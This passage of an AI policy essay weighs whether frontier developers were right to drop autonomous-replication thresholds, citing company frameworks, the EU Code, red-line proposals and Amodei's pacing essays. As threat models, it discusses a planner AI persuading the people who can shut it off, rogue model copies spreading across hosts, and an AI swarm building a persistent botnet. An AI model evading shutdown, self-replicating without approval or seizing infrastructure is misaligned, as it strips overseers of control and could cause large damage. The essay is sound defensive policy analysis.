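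OpenAI's removal of persuasion does not fit this pattern, because persuasion is one of the main ways a superior planner confined to a data centre could gain power. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to this more than to any other change. OpenAI argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions and do not meet its definition of severe harm. That may be true of political advertising, but it is less convincing for a system that only has to persuade the few people who can switch it off.

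### Public rules and red lines

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives replication more prominence. Companies that sign it agree to assess four kinds of systemic risk, including loss of control. The Code lists self-replication among the possible sources of that risk, along with self-improvement, deception and several others. However, it leaves companies to define their own risk levels.

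OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, partly to meet the Code and a California law on frontier AI. The document defines loss of control in much the same words as the Code, but its list of sources mentions self-improvement twice and never mentions self-replication. This could be an editing slip. One example in the top tier is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", which is nearly the definition of ARA. But to reach that tier, a model must also outperform the most expert humans on most complex projects. The framework therefore includes replication only as something a superior planner might do, and a small open-weight model that could spread but not plan would never reach the tier. OpenAI calls all its loss-of-control tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

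Governments and scientists have been more willing than companies to single out copying. In May 2024, ministers from more than two dozen countries met in Seoul and named autonomous replication and adaptation without human permission as a possible source of severe risk. The UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench the following year and was still reporting replication results in December 2025, after the three companies had removed their thresholds. A government institute has good reason to keep testing because it must also consider models that no domestic company controls.

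The strictest wording comes from a group of Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024. They proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. The call gave a ban on self-replicating systems as one example. Segerie's organisation helped coordinate the call.

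Models arguably crossed the Beijing line within a year, in the Fudan experiments. A government that enforced the wording literally would have to ban models that millions of people already have, most of which could not sustain a population of copies for a week. A ban on releasing systems that can sustain a population against realistic defences would be more useful, but nobody yet has a test for that.

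### What each account recommends

If replication is the main driver, the crucial decision is whether to let weights leave the developer's control, because no later measure can bring them back. Developers should therefore guard their weights closely and be cautious about publishing them. OpenAI lists encryption, constant monitoring and approval by more than one person among its current protections. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued for stronger principles, such as making it hard even for the company's own staff to download weights.

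Hosting companies also matter because rogue copies need somewhere to run. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, the services that host models, the businesses that use them and ordinary users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI presents this as a cyber defence measure, but it would also lower R. A host that checked who its customers were and investigated unexplained activity would prevent some copying and remove other copies sooner.

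Under the cognition account, these measures are useful but insufficient, because the dangerous system may be running on its owner's hardware with the owner's permission. Supporters of this account would rather limit how fast abilities grow and how much AI research companies hand over to AI. Outsiders would also need a different kind of access, because they can test a model for replication before its release but can only detect accelerating research by watching a company for months, as METR did at Anthropic.

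The clearest proposal for such limits comes from Amodei (2026), who heads a company that would have to obey them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons for slowing down, which correspond closely to the two accounts. The first is recursive self-improvement, which Amodei believes has made AI advance drastically faster since roughly the summer. The second is the Hugging Face incident. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months (about March to September 2027), a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

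A disaster of that size would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and a persistent botnet might also count as impossible to remedy. But Amodei's forecast depends on the swarm becoming more capable while its misalignment stays about the same. It depends little on the number of agents, since companies already run more agents than took part in July. Even Amodei's botnet warning is therefore largely about capability, which helps explain why slowing capability growth is supposed to address both dangers.

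The essay proposes three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators permanent access much like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes agreement difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

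Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment research. If models would otherwise reach a critical level in one year, developers would have to halve the pace to gain another year, or cut it to a third to gain two. That November, the sequel *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But it also calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

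Support for some kind of slowdown now extends beyond Anthropic. OpenAI has said it will promote international methods for deciding when to slow or stop development, and it quotes its chief scientist's call for "extreme caution" about rapid progress, including possible self-improvement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race between companies is dangerous but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was leading that race and preparing to go public, so a slowdown on its terms might protect its lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If that is too optimistic, an extra year or two may not be enough.

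The two sets of measures can also work against each other. Limits on the leading companies would not affect weights that are already public, and open-weight models would catch up unless the limits also covered their developers. Defenders would then have less of an advantage over any rogue copies of those models. A ban on publishing weights would avoid this, but it would not limit research inside the leading companies and would leave fewer people in control of the most capable AI.

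### Whether to restore the replication thresholds

The best argument for dropping the thresholds is that they were of little use for the models they covered. A closed frontier model would be hard to move and could do plenty of harm without leaving, which is roughly why METR gave a replication threshold lower priority. An easy replication test would also raise too many alarms now that small models can install themselves. If every new model passed, the company would have to pay for safeguards against a mostly absent danger or learn to ignore the result.

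Mowshowitz objects that defending only against threats somebody can describe in detail is bound to fail, especially against autonomous replication. The objection has some force because OpenAI made the change on the grounds that the threat model was immature, and people would expect their picture of something that has never happened to be immature. However, the same argument would support a threshold for almost any imaginable danger, so it cannot settle which dangers deserve one.

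A more specific objection is that thresholds for other dangers can miss the models most likely to spread. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, would probably be far below any threshold for accelerating AI research. Its developer, Alibaba, is not bound by the frameworks of the three American companies, but OpenAI and Google also publish the weights of some smaller models. Under OpenAI's rules, releasing a model's weights can require a new assessment. That assessment must cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and self-improvement, but it need not cover replication.

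Dropping the replication threshold therefore seems reasonable for large closed models, provided their developers continue to contain and monitor them. The case is much weaker when a company is about to publish a model's weights. A useful threshold for such models would be based on a contained test against active defenders, and the company would need the result before release.
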